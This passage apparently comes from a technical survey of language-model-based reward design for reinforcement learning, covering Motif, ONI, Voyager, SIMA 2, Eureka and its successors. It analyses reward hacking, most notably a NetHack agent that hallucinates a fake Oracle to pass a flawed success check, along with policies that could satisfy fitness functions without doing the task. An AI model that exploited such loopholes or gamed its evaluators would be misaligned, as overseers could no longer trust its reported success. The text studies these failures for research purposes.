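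The agent trains with PPO on a weighted sum of this reward and the environment's own. Motif's reward is therefore a bonus added to the environment's reward, or a replacement for it when the environment's weight is zero. Klissarov and colleagues compare it to a value function because it rewards opening a door before the agent has found anything behind it. Using the scores as potentials would also reward opening the door, but the agent would lose that reward when it moved on, whereas Motif's agent keeps it. Potentials would probably not help much in NetHack, because most screens have no message and the agent would usually lose the reward on the next step.

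### Higher scores without the score

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues averaged these results over ten random seeds. Established novelty bonuses hardly helped on this task. A version of Motif that valued every message equally was not competitive either, so Llama 2's preferences mattered as well as the messages.

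The result concerns the policies that PPO found, since no policy can outscore the one that maximizes the score. The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, where each new level has more dangerous monsters. The agent trained on Motif's reward stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. An agent can therefore do better on the original objective by training on a different one that is easier to learn from.

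However, Motif's reward was not independent of the score. The prompt mentioned the score, and the messages came from an agent that had trained on the score for a billion steps. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the hints about good play from the prompt, the agent still did well, but clearly worse than before. Removing the highest-scoring games from the data made little difference as long as about 100,000 pairs remained.

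The two rewards also lead agents to treat the player's pet differently. Killing the pet earns points, and the agent trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed it 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs. Llama 2 ranked messages about kicking the kitten among the lowest, but the cut-off turns their scores into zeros, so kicking it doesn't directly reduce the agent's reward.

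On tasks that give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, with or without random network distillation. Motif made considerable progress on both tasks, even without the task reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, it learned faster than random network distillation but ended with a lower success rate.

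Llama 2's preferences had faults, such as a general bias towards longer messages. Changing the prompt changed the agent's behaviour, but it also produced some odd rewards. When the prompt favoured gold, the agent collected about twice as much of it, but the reward model also ranked "You hear someone counting money." higher. When the prompt favoured combat, the agent killed two and a half times as many monsters, but the reward model also gave a higher value to the message asking the player to confirm an attack on the little dog.

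### Hallucinating the Oracle

The hardest task in the set gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never went past the first level.

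The agent had learned to survive there for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. Monsters look like other characters to a hallucinating player, so the agent then approached a monster without attacking it and waited for it to look like the Oracle. The agent received the reward because the program that checks the task only tests whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle.

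Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that optimising the sum of two rewards produces unwanted behaviour even though optimising either one alone produces acceptable behaviour. Agents trained only on the task reward did not find the trick. An agent trained only on messages has no particular reason to look for an Oracle.

The task reward was harmless alone only because agents trained on it never lived long enough to reach either the Oracle or the loophole already in its check. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the task reward then gave it a reason to use those skills on a mould, so a designer who tested each reward separately would have seen nothing wrong. The trick may even have been the best policy under the task reward from the start. An exploration prior that taught the same skills could have had the same result, with no language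 model in the reward.

The agent gives up some of Motif's reward when it leaves a monster alone, but the amount is small compared with the task reward. The published settings weighted the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1. Before discounting, finding the Oracle therefore added 500 to the agent's total reward, while a new message one standard deviation above the average added 0.1.

The behaviour disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues slightly reworded the instructions to Llama 2, for example by asking it to comment on its uncertainty and by calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". The agent trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. A reader could not have predicted this change from the two prompts, and they gave similar results on the score task.

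Correcting the success check is a more reliable fix. In another version of the task, success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, and Motif still succeeded, though less often. The success rate on the original task would not have exposed the problem because it counted hallucinated Oracles as well as the real one.

### Labelling events while the agent trains

Motif requires messages from a well-trained agent's games, but a designer with only a sparse reward may not have such an agent. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* with ONI, a system that labels messages from the agent's own games during training.

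The agent plays 480 copies of NetHack at once and takes up to 30,000 steps per second, far more than a language model can read. ONI therefore puts unlabelled messages in a queue. A language model on a separate machine works through the queue, newest message first, and training continues without waiting for it. In a run of two billion steps, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model labelled about 810,000 captions, or 0.04% of what the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the labels into a reward:

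| Version | What the language model decides | What the agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether a message is helpful | 1 if the stored label is "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Classification | Whether a message is helpful | 1 if a network trained on the labels predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of two messages is better | A score learned as in Motif |

ONI's reward changes during training. In the retrieval version, a message gives no reward until it has been labeled as helpful. ONI keeps labeling messages as the agent reaches new parts of the game, whereas Motif's reward model stays fixed and may have to score messages unlike any in its data. The drawback is that ONI's objective keeps changing and depends on which messages the agent happened to produce.

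Over five seeds, the classification version matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth levels. It did worse than Motif on the Oracle task, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can hack that task, so Motif may not have found the real Oracle more often. Without any task reward, the classification version beat Motif on three of four measures (gold, experience level, dungeon level and places explored).

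The simpler retrieval version came close to these results, and the ranking version brought no clear gain over classification. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks cover only the beginning of NetHack, where a few messages keep recurring. A yes-or-no label rewards finding a few gold pieces as much as finding several hundred, which may be a bigger drawback later in the game.

Quadrupling the number of processors for the language model produced many more labels but about the same performance. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the retrieval version got much worse, but the classification version did not, because its network could generalise to messages without a label. They also reran Motif with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on the score and Oracle tasks. Klissarov and colleagues had found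 that larger models gave higher success rates with the older Llama 2.

A variant of ELLM that takes little compute and compares messages with a goal by their words alone also did nearly as well as Motif and ONI on these tasks. It failed completely unless the reward was reduced for repeated messages. Zheng and colleagues also tested two instructions, one to collect gold without killing and one to kill without collecting gold. The instructions use almost the same words, but the variant's two agents behaved almost identically when they should have behaved differently. ONI's agents each did as instructed, because its language model distinguished the two meanings.

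### A judge that decides which skills to keep

In Motif and ONI, the model's verdicts are part of a reward that PPO maximises. Voyager has no such reward. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe a system that plays Minecraft through programs written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whose weights stay fixed throughout. All that Voyager accumulates is a library of programs and a record of the tasks it has tried. It works in a loop:

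1. GPT-4 proposes the next task from the player's inventory, surroundings and record of past tasks. Its standing instruction is to discover as many diverse things as possible.
2. The system retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library, and GPT-4 writes JavaScript code for the new task.
3. The game runs the code and returns its messages and any errors.
4. A separate GPT-4 call, the success judge, receives the task and the player's state and decides whether the player has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to change.
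5. If the judge accepts the result, the program enters the library. Otherwise GPT-4 revises it, and after four failed rounds Voyager records the task as failed and moves on.

The judge's verdicts therefore shape learning much as a reward would, even though no gradient is involved. Only the programs it accepts are kept for later programs to build on. Minecraft has no prescribed goal, so there is no task reward to compare the verdicts with.

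Voyager obtained 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents it was compared with. Starting with nothing in a new world but using its library of stored programs, it succeeded in all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, taking about 20 rounds for each. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, succeeded in no attempts by itself and in four with Voyager's library. This is indirect evidence that the judge's verdicts were usually right, since the library would hardly have helped another system if the judge had let in mostly faulty programs.

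### Choosing the task and judging the result

Take an agent that receives a task $g$ in words, as in the second version of ELLM. Let $p(g)$ be the share of practice that the proposer gives to each task, and let $V(\tau, g)$ be the judge's verdict on an attempt $\tau$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent trained on these verdicts maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_g p(g)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)}\left[V(\tau, g)\right]$$

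As with the practice grids in DoorKey, changing $p$ does not alter the best policy if the agent can learn each task separately and no task drops out entirely. Changing $V$ can alter it. So proposing a task changes what the agent practises, and judging it changes what counts as success. (A real network has limited capacity and training time, so the choice of tasks still affects which skills it learns well.)

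Voyager divides the work in the same way, although it does not use gradients to maximise this sum. Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced or removed each part and counted the items the system obtained, a measure that does not depend on the judge.

| | Task proposer | Success judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the experiment | Random tasks | No verdicts |
| Effect on items obtained | 93% fewer | 73% fewer |
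| Documented error | Asked for a copper sword, which the game does not have | Did not accept spider string as evidence of a dead spider |
| Immediate cost of the error | Rounds spent on an impossible task | Further rounds on a finished task |

Applied to the full system's 63 items, these reductions leave about four with random tasks and about 17 without the judge. Random tasks do so badly because many are too hard when attempted out of order. A curriculum written by experts also did worse than GPT-4's because it did not account for the player's current situation. The result without the judge shows that Voyager needs some signal for when to stop revising a program and move on, but it is little evidence about how accurate that signal has to be.

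The judge also restricts what the proposer can suggest, even if every verdict it gives is correct. It receives the player's status as text and cannot see the game, so the prompt for proposals rules out tasks that need visual confirmation, including all placing, building, planting and trading. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up that investigates the use of images, describes Voyager's proposals as focused on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. When people took over the judge's role and described what they saw, Voyager could build a house and a Nether portal.

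The spider string was a missed success, which wastes time but adds no faulty code to the library. Wrongly accepting a failure is worse, because later programs may build on the stored code. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also accepts 5% of failures. On a task where 20 programs in 100 work, it accepts those 20 and four others, so a sixth of the accepted programs are faulty. On a task where only two in 100 work, it accepts those two and about five others, so roughly 70% are faulty. The judge is therefore much less reliable on tasks the agent can barely do, and a proposer that keeps looking for harder tasks will set tasks like these.

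Training on the judge's verdicts makes any behaviour the judge accepts more frequent, including failures it accepts by mistake. An error rate measured on early attempts may therefore underestimate the rate on later ones. Voyager does not train on the verdicts, although GPT-4 revises each program in response to the judge's criticism.

### When the judge also measures the progress

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) combines a proposer and a judge in a system that updates the agent's weights. The agent, from Google DeepMind, is a version of the company's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. When the agent practices in an unfamiliar game, one Gemini model proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its present situation. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains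 on its own scored attempts.

The judge follows a written rubric that covers completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The proposer also receives the scores, so that it can concentrate on weak skills. A mistaken high score can therefore reward a failure and lead the proposer to drop a skill that still needs practice.

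The SIMA Team first tested the judge with a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on before. At the start, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, the same Gemini judge produced both the training scores and these results. Some of the improvement may come from the agent learning what the judge scores highly, and the rubric may also penalise human players for looking around.

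The full system, in which Gemini also proposed the tasks, had a more independent test. People instructed the trained agent step by step through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on the judge's score, so this is better evidence that it had learned something real. But this is a single demonstration, and it doesn't show how often the judge was wrong.

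The SIMA Team also let the agent practise in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model. Its scores, again given by the judge, rose on nearly all of the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. In the team's separate evaluation of SIMA 2, five people independently rated each video of a task that no program could check, because human raters do not always agree on what counts as success. Rating a sample of the practice videos the same way would show how much of the rise is real.

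## Having the model write reward code: Eureka and its successors

A language model that judges an agent's attempts has to stay available throughout training, or a smaller network has to learn to imitate it. A model that writes reward code finishes before the agent starts training. The program then runs millions of times with almost no computation, and a person can read it. But reward code that looks sensible may still train a poor policy, and it is hard to tell in advance which programs will work. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 write many programs, trained a policy on each one, and kept the program whose policy did best.

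To compare policies, Eureka needs a measure of success that is separate from the rewards the model writes. The designer has to supply this fitness function $F$, which takes a trained policy and returns a number, such as how fast a robot runs. $F$ still works if it is too sparse to train on, because the search uses it only to rank policies after training.

### From source code to a revised reward

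One run of the search works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's observations. A script removes the rest, including any existing reward function.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. PPO trains one policy on each program that runs without errors, and $F$ scores the policies.
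4. The system takes the program with the best score and compiles a text report on its training, which lists the value of each reward component and of $F$ at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives that program and the report, and writes 16 revised programs. The search then returns to step 3.

After five rounds, the search outputs the best program found in any round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task from different random starts, for a total of $5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$ candidate programs. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

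Writing 16 programs at once protects the search against faulty code. If half of all programs crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be about one in 65,000. In every task Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

The component report helps GPT-4 decide what to change, which a single fitness score cannot do. In one search for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, GPT-4 had added the exponential of the robot's forward speed to the exponential of its torso height. According to the report, the speed component rose from about 1 to about 200 during training, while the height component stayed near 3.3 and so made up less than 2% of the reward by the end. GPT-4 then divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which reduces that component to about 2.9 at the same speed. It also rescaled the height component and added a penalty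 for using energy. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

When Ma and colleagues left the component values out of the report and kept only the fitness scores, the average result on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses for robots with more complicated bodies. The 28.6% figure is an average over separate searches, whereas their other results use the best search for each task. Writing 16 programs and then revising them in a second round of 16 also did better than writing 32 at once.

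### One reward program, line by line

The Shadow Hand is a simulated robot hand with five fingers. It has to turn an object to a target orientation, after which the simulator sets a new target, and $F$ counts how many targets in a row the hand reaches. GPT-4's first program rewarded only alignment with the target and scored 9.29. A revised program scored 10.43. Shortened and written for a single hand, it does the following:

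```python
alignment = sum(object_rot * goal_rot)
rot_diff = abs(alignment - 1) / 2
rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rot_diff)

speed = norm(object_angvel)
penalty = exp(-10 * (speed - 5)) if speed > 5 else 0

total_reward = rotation_reward - penalty
```

The simulator stores each orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. The first line multiplies each of the object's numbers by the target's matching number and adds the results, which gives 1 when the two quaternions are the same. The second line converts this sum into a difference that ranges from 0 to 1, and the third converts the difference into a reward. A perfectly aligned object earns 1 per step, an object 45 degrees away earns about 0.47, and one 90 degrees away earns about 0.05. The reward changes quickly near the target but barely changes far from it.

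These three lines contain a mistake. Every orientation has two quaternions, which differ only in sign. If the object's quaternion has the opposite sign to the target's, a perfectly aligned object gets an alignment of −1 and a reward of $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. The fitness function depends only on the angle between the orientations, so it counts the same orientation as a success.

The next two lines measure how fast the object is spinning and compute a penalty. According to GPT-4's explanation, the penalty was for high speeds, to encourage stable motion. But the minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the speed rises. Just above 5 radians per second the penalty is 1, at 5.1 it is 0.37, and at 6 it is less than 0.0001, so the agent loses almost no reward when the object spins very fast.

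The program still scored higher than the one before it, but each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be chance. The search evaluates only the policy each program produces, so faults in the code remain if they do not lower the fitness score.

### The policy has one objective and the search has another

Each policy trains only on its written reward $R$. In the classification used so far, this is a replaced reward. The search then looks for the program whose policy does best on $F$. If $J_R$ is the expected return under $R$, and $\pi_R$ is the policy that PPO produces when it tries to maximise that return, the two levels are

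$$\pi_R \approx \arg\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi), \qquad R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{C}} F(\pi_R)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidate programs. A policy never receives $F$ as a reward. But $F$ determines which policy survives, so the whole system still optimises $F$, in a roundabout way.

This removes some exploits but not others. Suppose $F$ is a humanoid's forward speed and the designer wants the humanoid to run fast and safely.

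| What the trained policy does | Written reward | Fitness | What happens to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still and collects a reward for good posture | High | Low | The search discards it |
| Runs fast with a gait that would damage a real robot | High | High | The search may select it |
| Runs well, but would find an exploit with more training | High | High | The search may select it |

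Selection works well for the kind of failure in the first row. A written reward can have a serious fault, such as reward flooding, but this does no lasting harm if the resulting policy scores badly and another candidate scores better.

In the second row, the policy's behaviour satisfies both the written reward and the fitness function, so the search has no basis for rejecting it. One of the published tasks could allow this. In the task description, two robot hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function checks only whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues started the search from the human-written reward for this task, and the success rate rose from 11% to 91%. Neither the human program nor GPT-4's revision has a term for water. The 91% therefore measures how often the spout got close to the bucket, and a policy that held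 the kettle upright beside the bucket could score just as well.

The more reward programs a search tries, the more likely it is that one will produce a policy that exploits a fault in $F$. Suppose that one program in 100 produces such a policy, and that programs are independent. A batch of 16 then has a 15% chance of containing at least one such program, and a set of 400 has a 98% chance. If the exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, the search will select it. Real candidates aren't independent, because revised programs resemble their predecessors, but the risk still grows with the number of programs.

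The third row is possible because the search tests the policy that PPO found, which may be far from the best policy under the written reward. In the Shadow Hand task, a target counts as reached when the object is within 0.1 radians of it. A hand that held the object 0.11 radians away would earn about 0.98 per step while it stayed there, but have zero fitness. Reaching the target brings a new target and usually a much lower reward. During training on the first program, which had the same rotation term, the average was about 0.34 per step. Stopping just short would therefore earn nearly three times as much reward as doing the task. PPO did not learn to do this, perhaps because it is hard to hold an object so precisely. A designer who later uses a better algorithm to train on the selected reward would have to measure fitness again.

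Selection can also correct a mistake in the instructions, because the search follows the fitness function when the two disagree. The published description of one task, DoorOpenInward, gives the goal as closing an open door, but the task's name and fitness function appear to require opening a closed one. A program that faithfully followed the description would score badly, and the report of that score would lead GPT-4 to rewrite the reward.

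### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues compared the selected rewards with the original ones, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a fast robot simulator, and ranged from balancing a pole to turning an object in one hand. The other 20 came from a benchmark called Dexterity and require two robot hands to work together.

The Eureka paper's headline result is that Eureka did better than human experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. These were all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The count includes tasks on which Eureka only matched the human reward, so the share of clear wins is probably lower.

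The other headline figure is an average gain of 52%. It uses a normalised score,

$$\frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\left|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}\right|}$$

where $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the result of training directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 matches the human reward. Because a few tasks had extremely high scores, Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before they took the average, which came to 1.52. The typical gain may have been much smaller than half. If eight tasks had scored 3 and the other 21 had exactly matched the human reward, the average gain would have been 55%.

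The comparison was not entirely fair to either side. The PPO settings had been tuned to make the human rewards work well, and Ma and colleagues used them unchanged for Eureka. But Eureka could choose among up to 400 programs by their fitness scores, while each task had only one fixed human reward. Some of Eureka's advantage may therefore come from the size of its search, which is legitimate in practice but weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 understands reward design.

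Ma and colleagues also used the same fitness function, $F$, for selection and for evaluation. During the search, they trained one policy on each candidate reward. For the final comparison, they trained five new policies on the selected reward, took the best of ten checkpoints from each run, and averaged the five scores. The new runs protect against choosing a reward program because of one lucky policy, but not against a fault in $F$, because a policy that exploits the fault will also score well in the final test. To detect such a fault, an evaluator needs a measure that wasn't used for selection.

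Eureka also helped with a task that had no existing human reward, spinning a pen between the fingers of the Shadow Hand. GPT-4 wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy trained on that task first. The policy then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin, and learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Policies trained only on random orientations or only on the sequence couldn't complete a single spin. All three used the same reward, so the order of the practice tasks made the difference.

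### Rewards that disagree with the human ones

The programs mostly differed from the human rewards. Ma and colleagues took the steps from training runs on Eureka's rewards in the Isaac tasks and computed each step's reward under both Eureka's program and the human one. The correlation between the two was mostly weak and tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative even though Eureka's policy did much better. They conclude that Eureka can discover reward design principles that run counter to human intuition.

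The measurements are good evidence that GPT-4 was not just rewording known reward functions. They do not establish that it had found a better idea of what the task required, because two rewards can disagree at every step and still favour the same policies. For example, suppose the task reward along a three-step path is 0, 0 and 1. Potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 0.99$, potentials of 0, 1 and 2 along the path, and zero at the end changes the rewards to 0.99, 0.98 and −1. The two sequences have a correlation of almost exactly −1, although shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

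The published code is another reason for caution. One program for the Shadow Hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and did 45% better than it on the normalised score. Its rotation component gives the same reward for an object half a turn away from the target as for a perfectly aligned one. (If the object's quaternion has the opposite sign, an aligned object gets 65% more, which may be why the program works at all.) Another component should draw the fingertips towards the object, but it gives the full reward when a fingertip is more than 0.1 away and only 41% of it at a distance of 0.09. A separate penalty for distant fingertips partly offsets this. The flaws in both components look more like coding mistakes that didn't prevent learning than a new principle.

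In the other published example, a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. The correlation was −0.30, and the normalised score was 11.98. One component of GPT-4's reward is the exponential of 20 times the distance the drawer is open. At the distance that counts as success, this component alone adds over 2,400 per step, while the two components for reaching the handle together add at most 2. A correlation is very sensitive to extreme values like these. The program's idea is simply to reward the outcome far more than the steps towards it.

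Ma and colleagues suggest that Eureka succeeds partly because human designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. In the experiments that started from a human reward, GPT-4 often kept the same quantities and changed their scales and weights. These changes raised the success rate from 33% to 64% on a task in which one hand throws an object to the other.

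### Twenty viewers and a slower runner

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a fitness function that is easy to define, and that qualities such as a stable gait are hard to put into a formula. They therefore tried a version of the humanoid task in which a person watched the trained robot and described what was wrong. GPT-4 wrote only one program per round, and the person's comments replaced the component report.

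The first program rewarded forward speed and penalised energy use, and the robot moved forward in squat jumps. When the person asked for running, GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and staying upright. The robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. GPT-4 then penalised a low torso, and the robot hopped on one foot. The next revision encouraged equal use of both legs but dropped the penalty for a low torso, so the person had to ask for it again.

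Each comment dealt with a fault visible on video, so a fault in the code could go unnoticed, and at least one did. The penalty for having both feet off the ground sums over the feet of all the simulated robots training in parallel, so it penalizes each robot for the others' jumps. It also makes little sense for running, in which both feet regularly leave the ground.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students who had not worked on the project a video of the resulting robot and a video of the robot trained on the best reward from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot shaped by human feedback, even though it ran a bit slower. Twenty people and one pair of videos are a small sample, and the students did not measure safety. But the students' preferences had played no part in the search, and most of them preferred the slower robot. Forward speed and the viewers' preferences therefore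 form a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The search optimized the fitness function it was given, which left out something that people wanted.

### What the successors change

Eureka takes a lot of compute because it trains a policy for every working candidate. The methods below train fewer policies or allocate training differently, but each still needs a way to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

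| Method | How it generates rewards | What decides whether a reward is good |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 16 programs per round, five rounds, five searches | A fitness function |
| Text2Reward | One program, revised on request | A person who watches videos |
| CARD | One program per round, two rounds of revision | Labels for success and failure, then a training run |
| CoUR | Several versions of each reward component | A performance measure for each component |

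*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) appeared at about the same time as Eureka. GPT-4 writes one reward program from a compact description of the robot and its surroundings, given as Python classes, and sometimes an expert's reward for a similar task. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which reduced the share of faulty programs from about 10% to almost none. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains a policy. If a person watching the result is dissatisfied, GPT-4 revises the program based on their comments.

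The model-written rewards did about as well as expert rewards or better on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, including four where they clearly did better. Xie and colleagues also trained six movements for which no expert reward existed, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot. Success rates were between 94% and 100%, but Xie and colleagues judged success from the videos themselves, and independent viewers might have been stricter.

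Human comments can make a large difference when the first program is nearly right. In one task, a robot arm has to place a cube on top of another and let go. With an expert example in the prompt, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Without the example, the first program was worse and the comments helped less. Comments can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. When Xie and colleagues told a four-legged robot to lie down, it could lie with either side of its body facing up, and one sentence was enough to specify which they wanted.

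One of the four wins, on opening a cabinet door, is less impressive because the model's reward left out the final stage of the expert's reward, in which the robot steadies the door. The shorter task was easier to learn, so the learning curve looked better. The curve doesn't show whether the reward is an improvement, because that depends on whether the designer wanted the door held steady.

CARD, the system Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, reduces the number of training runs. It trains one policy on the first reward program and records some of the policy's successful and failed attempts. When GPT-4 revises the program, CARD first computes what the recorded attempts would have earned under the new reward. If the successes do not earn more than the failures often enough (at least 80% of the time in the experiments),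 CARD skips the training run and sends GPT-4 the evidence.

This reduces training and also the number of tokens (word fragments that the language model reads or writes). Sun and colleagues measured an average of about 14,000 tokens per task for CARD, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. On 12 manipulation tasks, CARD did at least as well as the other automated methods, matched or beat expert rewards on 10, and clearly beat them on three. Its programs crashed 12% of the time, compared with 17% for Eureka's and 48% for Text2Reward's. Xie and colleagues had reported a rate of only 10% for Text2Reward before correcting errors, so crash rates seem to depend heavily on the test conditions. A third round of revision improved CARD's performance on two difficult tasks but made it considerably worse on two others.

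CARD's check has a weakness that matters when success ends an episode. Failed attempts are often longer, so they can collect more reward in total. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the discounted sum for each attempt by its length:

$$\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Training, however, maximises the total reward without dividing it by episode length. With a bonus of 0.02 per step, the DoorKey agent earns 1.18 in total (0.059 per step) for reaching the goal in 20 steps, and 2.00 (0.003 per step) for loitering for 640 steps. This reward would easily pass the check, because dividing by length hides the higher total for loitering, and the agent would learn to loiter. A training run would expose the fault, since the success rate would fall. The check is therefore safer for rejecting bad rewards than for approving the others. It also still needs success labels, which are a simple fitness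 function.

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, works on individual components instead of whole programs. The system, CoUR, asks the language model for several versions of each component, such as the terms for speed and stability. It compares the versions as text and by meaning, using a model that represents code as lists of numbers, and gives component $R_i$ an uncertainty score:

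$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max\left(S_{\text{text}}(R_i),\ S_{\text{semantic}}(R_i)\right)$$

If the versions have a textual similarity of 0.4 and a semantic similarity of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. CoUR has the model rewrite components with high uncertainty. It then tunes the numbers in each component separately by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try, and adds the components together.

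Mo reports the following results on the same two sets of tasks that Eureka used:

| Reward | Isaac tasks, normalised score | Two-handed tasks, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| Eureka | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.9% |
| CoUR | 5.62 | 65.6% |

The gain on the two-handed tasks is easier to interpret than the gain on the Isaac tasks. The Isaac average is above 3, so it cannot have used Eureka's upper limit of 3, and extreme scores on one or two tasks could account for most of the lead. With nine tasks, raising one task's score by 27 would raise the average by 3. Mo gives no error bars for either column. In separate tests, the uncertainty scores reduced the number of training iterations by 20%, and Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than asking the language model to choose the numbers.

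Agreement between versions is a doubtful sign of quality, however, because a language model that makes the same mistake every time will get a low uncertainty score. This is a realistic worry. Two of the Shadow Hand programs that Ma and colleagues published contain the speed penalty that shrinks as the object spins faster, with different numbers but the same misplaced minus sign. Tuning the components separately can also miss errors. In the humanoid example, neither the speed component nor the posture component was wrong by itself, but their relative size caused the problem. CoUR can correct the balance only when it sets the final weights, so the result still depends on how well the designer can measure success for the task as a whole.

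## How written rewards are exploited, and how to detect it

Eureka can discard a faulty reward program, but a designer with only one or two programs has to diagnose and repair them. Wang and colleagues studied this situation in 13 environments, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and revising the rewards.

Nine of the environments were MiniGrid tasks. The other four were robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Two were arms that had to reach a target, and two were bodies that had to run or hop. PPO agents trained on the task reward alone, with one reward written by the language model, with a written reward that the model had revised up to three times, with a human-written reward, or with random network distillation. Most results are averages over ten random seeds. The language model wrote a new function for each seed, so the column for one written reward shows averages over ten different functions.

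| Task | Task reward only | One written reward | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap, corrected count | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The 58.3% for DoorKey-8×8 is an average over functions with very different results. The standard deviation was 47.3 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for ten results with this average, so most functions must have either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely. Ten agents trained on one of these functions had nearly identical results, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. In a further test that combined five functions with five training seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the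 variance (95% interval 66% to 100%). On a task like this, training once on each of several functions is therefore more informative than training several times on one.

A written reward can also make an agent worse. On the small DoorKey grid, which agents solve without help, one written reward lowered average success by about 15 points. In FourRooms, a grid of connected rooms with no key or door, agents did better with the task reward alone than with any kind of added reward, including the human-written one.

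On LavaGap, where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, one written reward lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%, using a corrected count of task success. The main results table in the same paper still gives the uncorrected figures of 64.3% for one written reward and 88.8% after revision, which make revision look like a large improvement over the task reward instead of a partial recovery. The correction lowered the result of every condition with an added reward but did not change the result for the task reward alone, as we would expect if the original count had included some of the added reward as success.

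### What was wrong with the code

Wang and colleagues read 49 functions that the system had revised and labelled the main problem in each. They found reward flooding in 23 and a misunderstanding of the environment or its programming interface in 17. The remaining nine were rare, mixed or unclear cases, and only one of them gave rewards too small to guide the agent. Because the sample contains only revised functions, it does not show how often a new function is faulty. The labels are also the researchers' own judgements.

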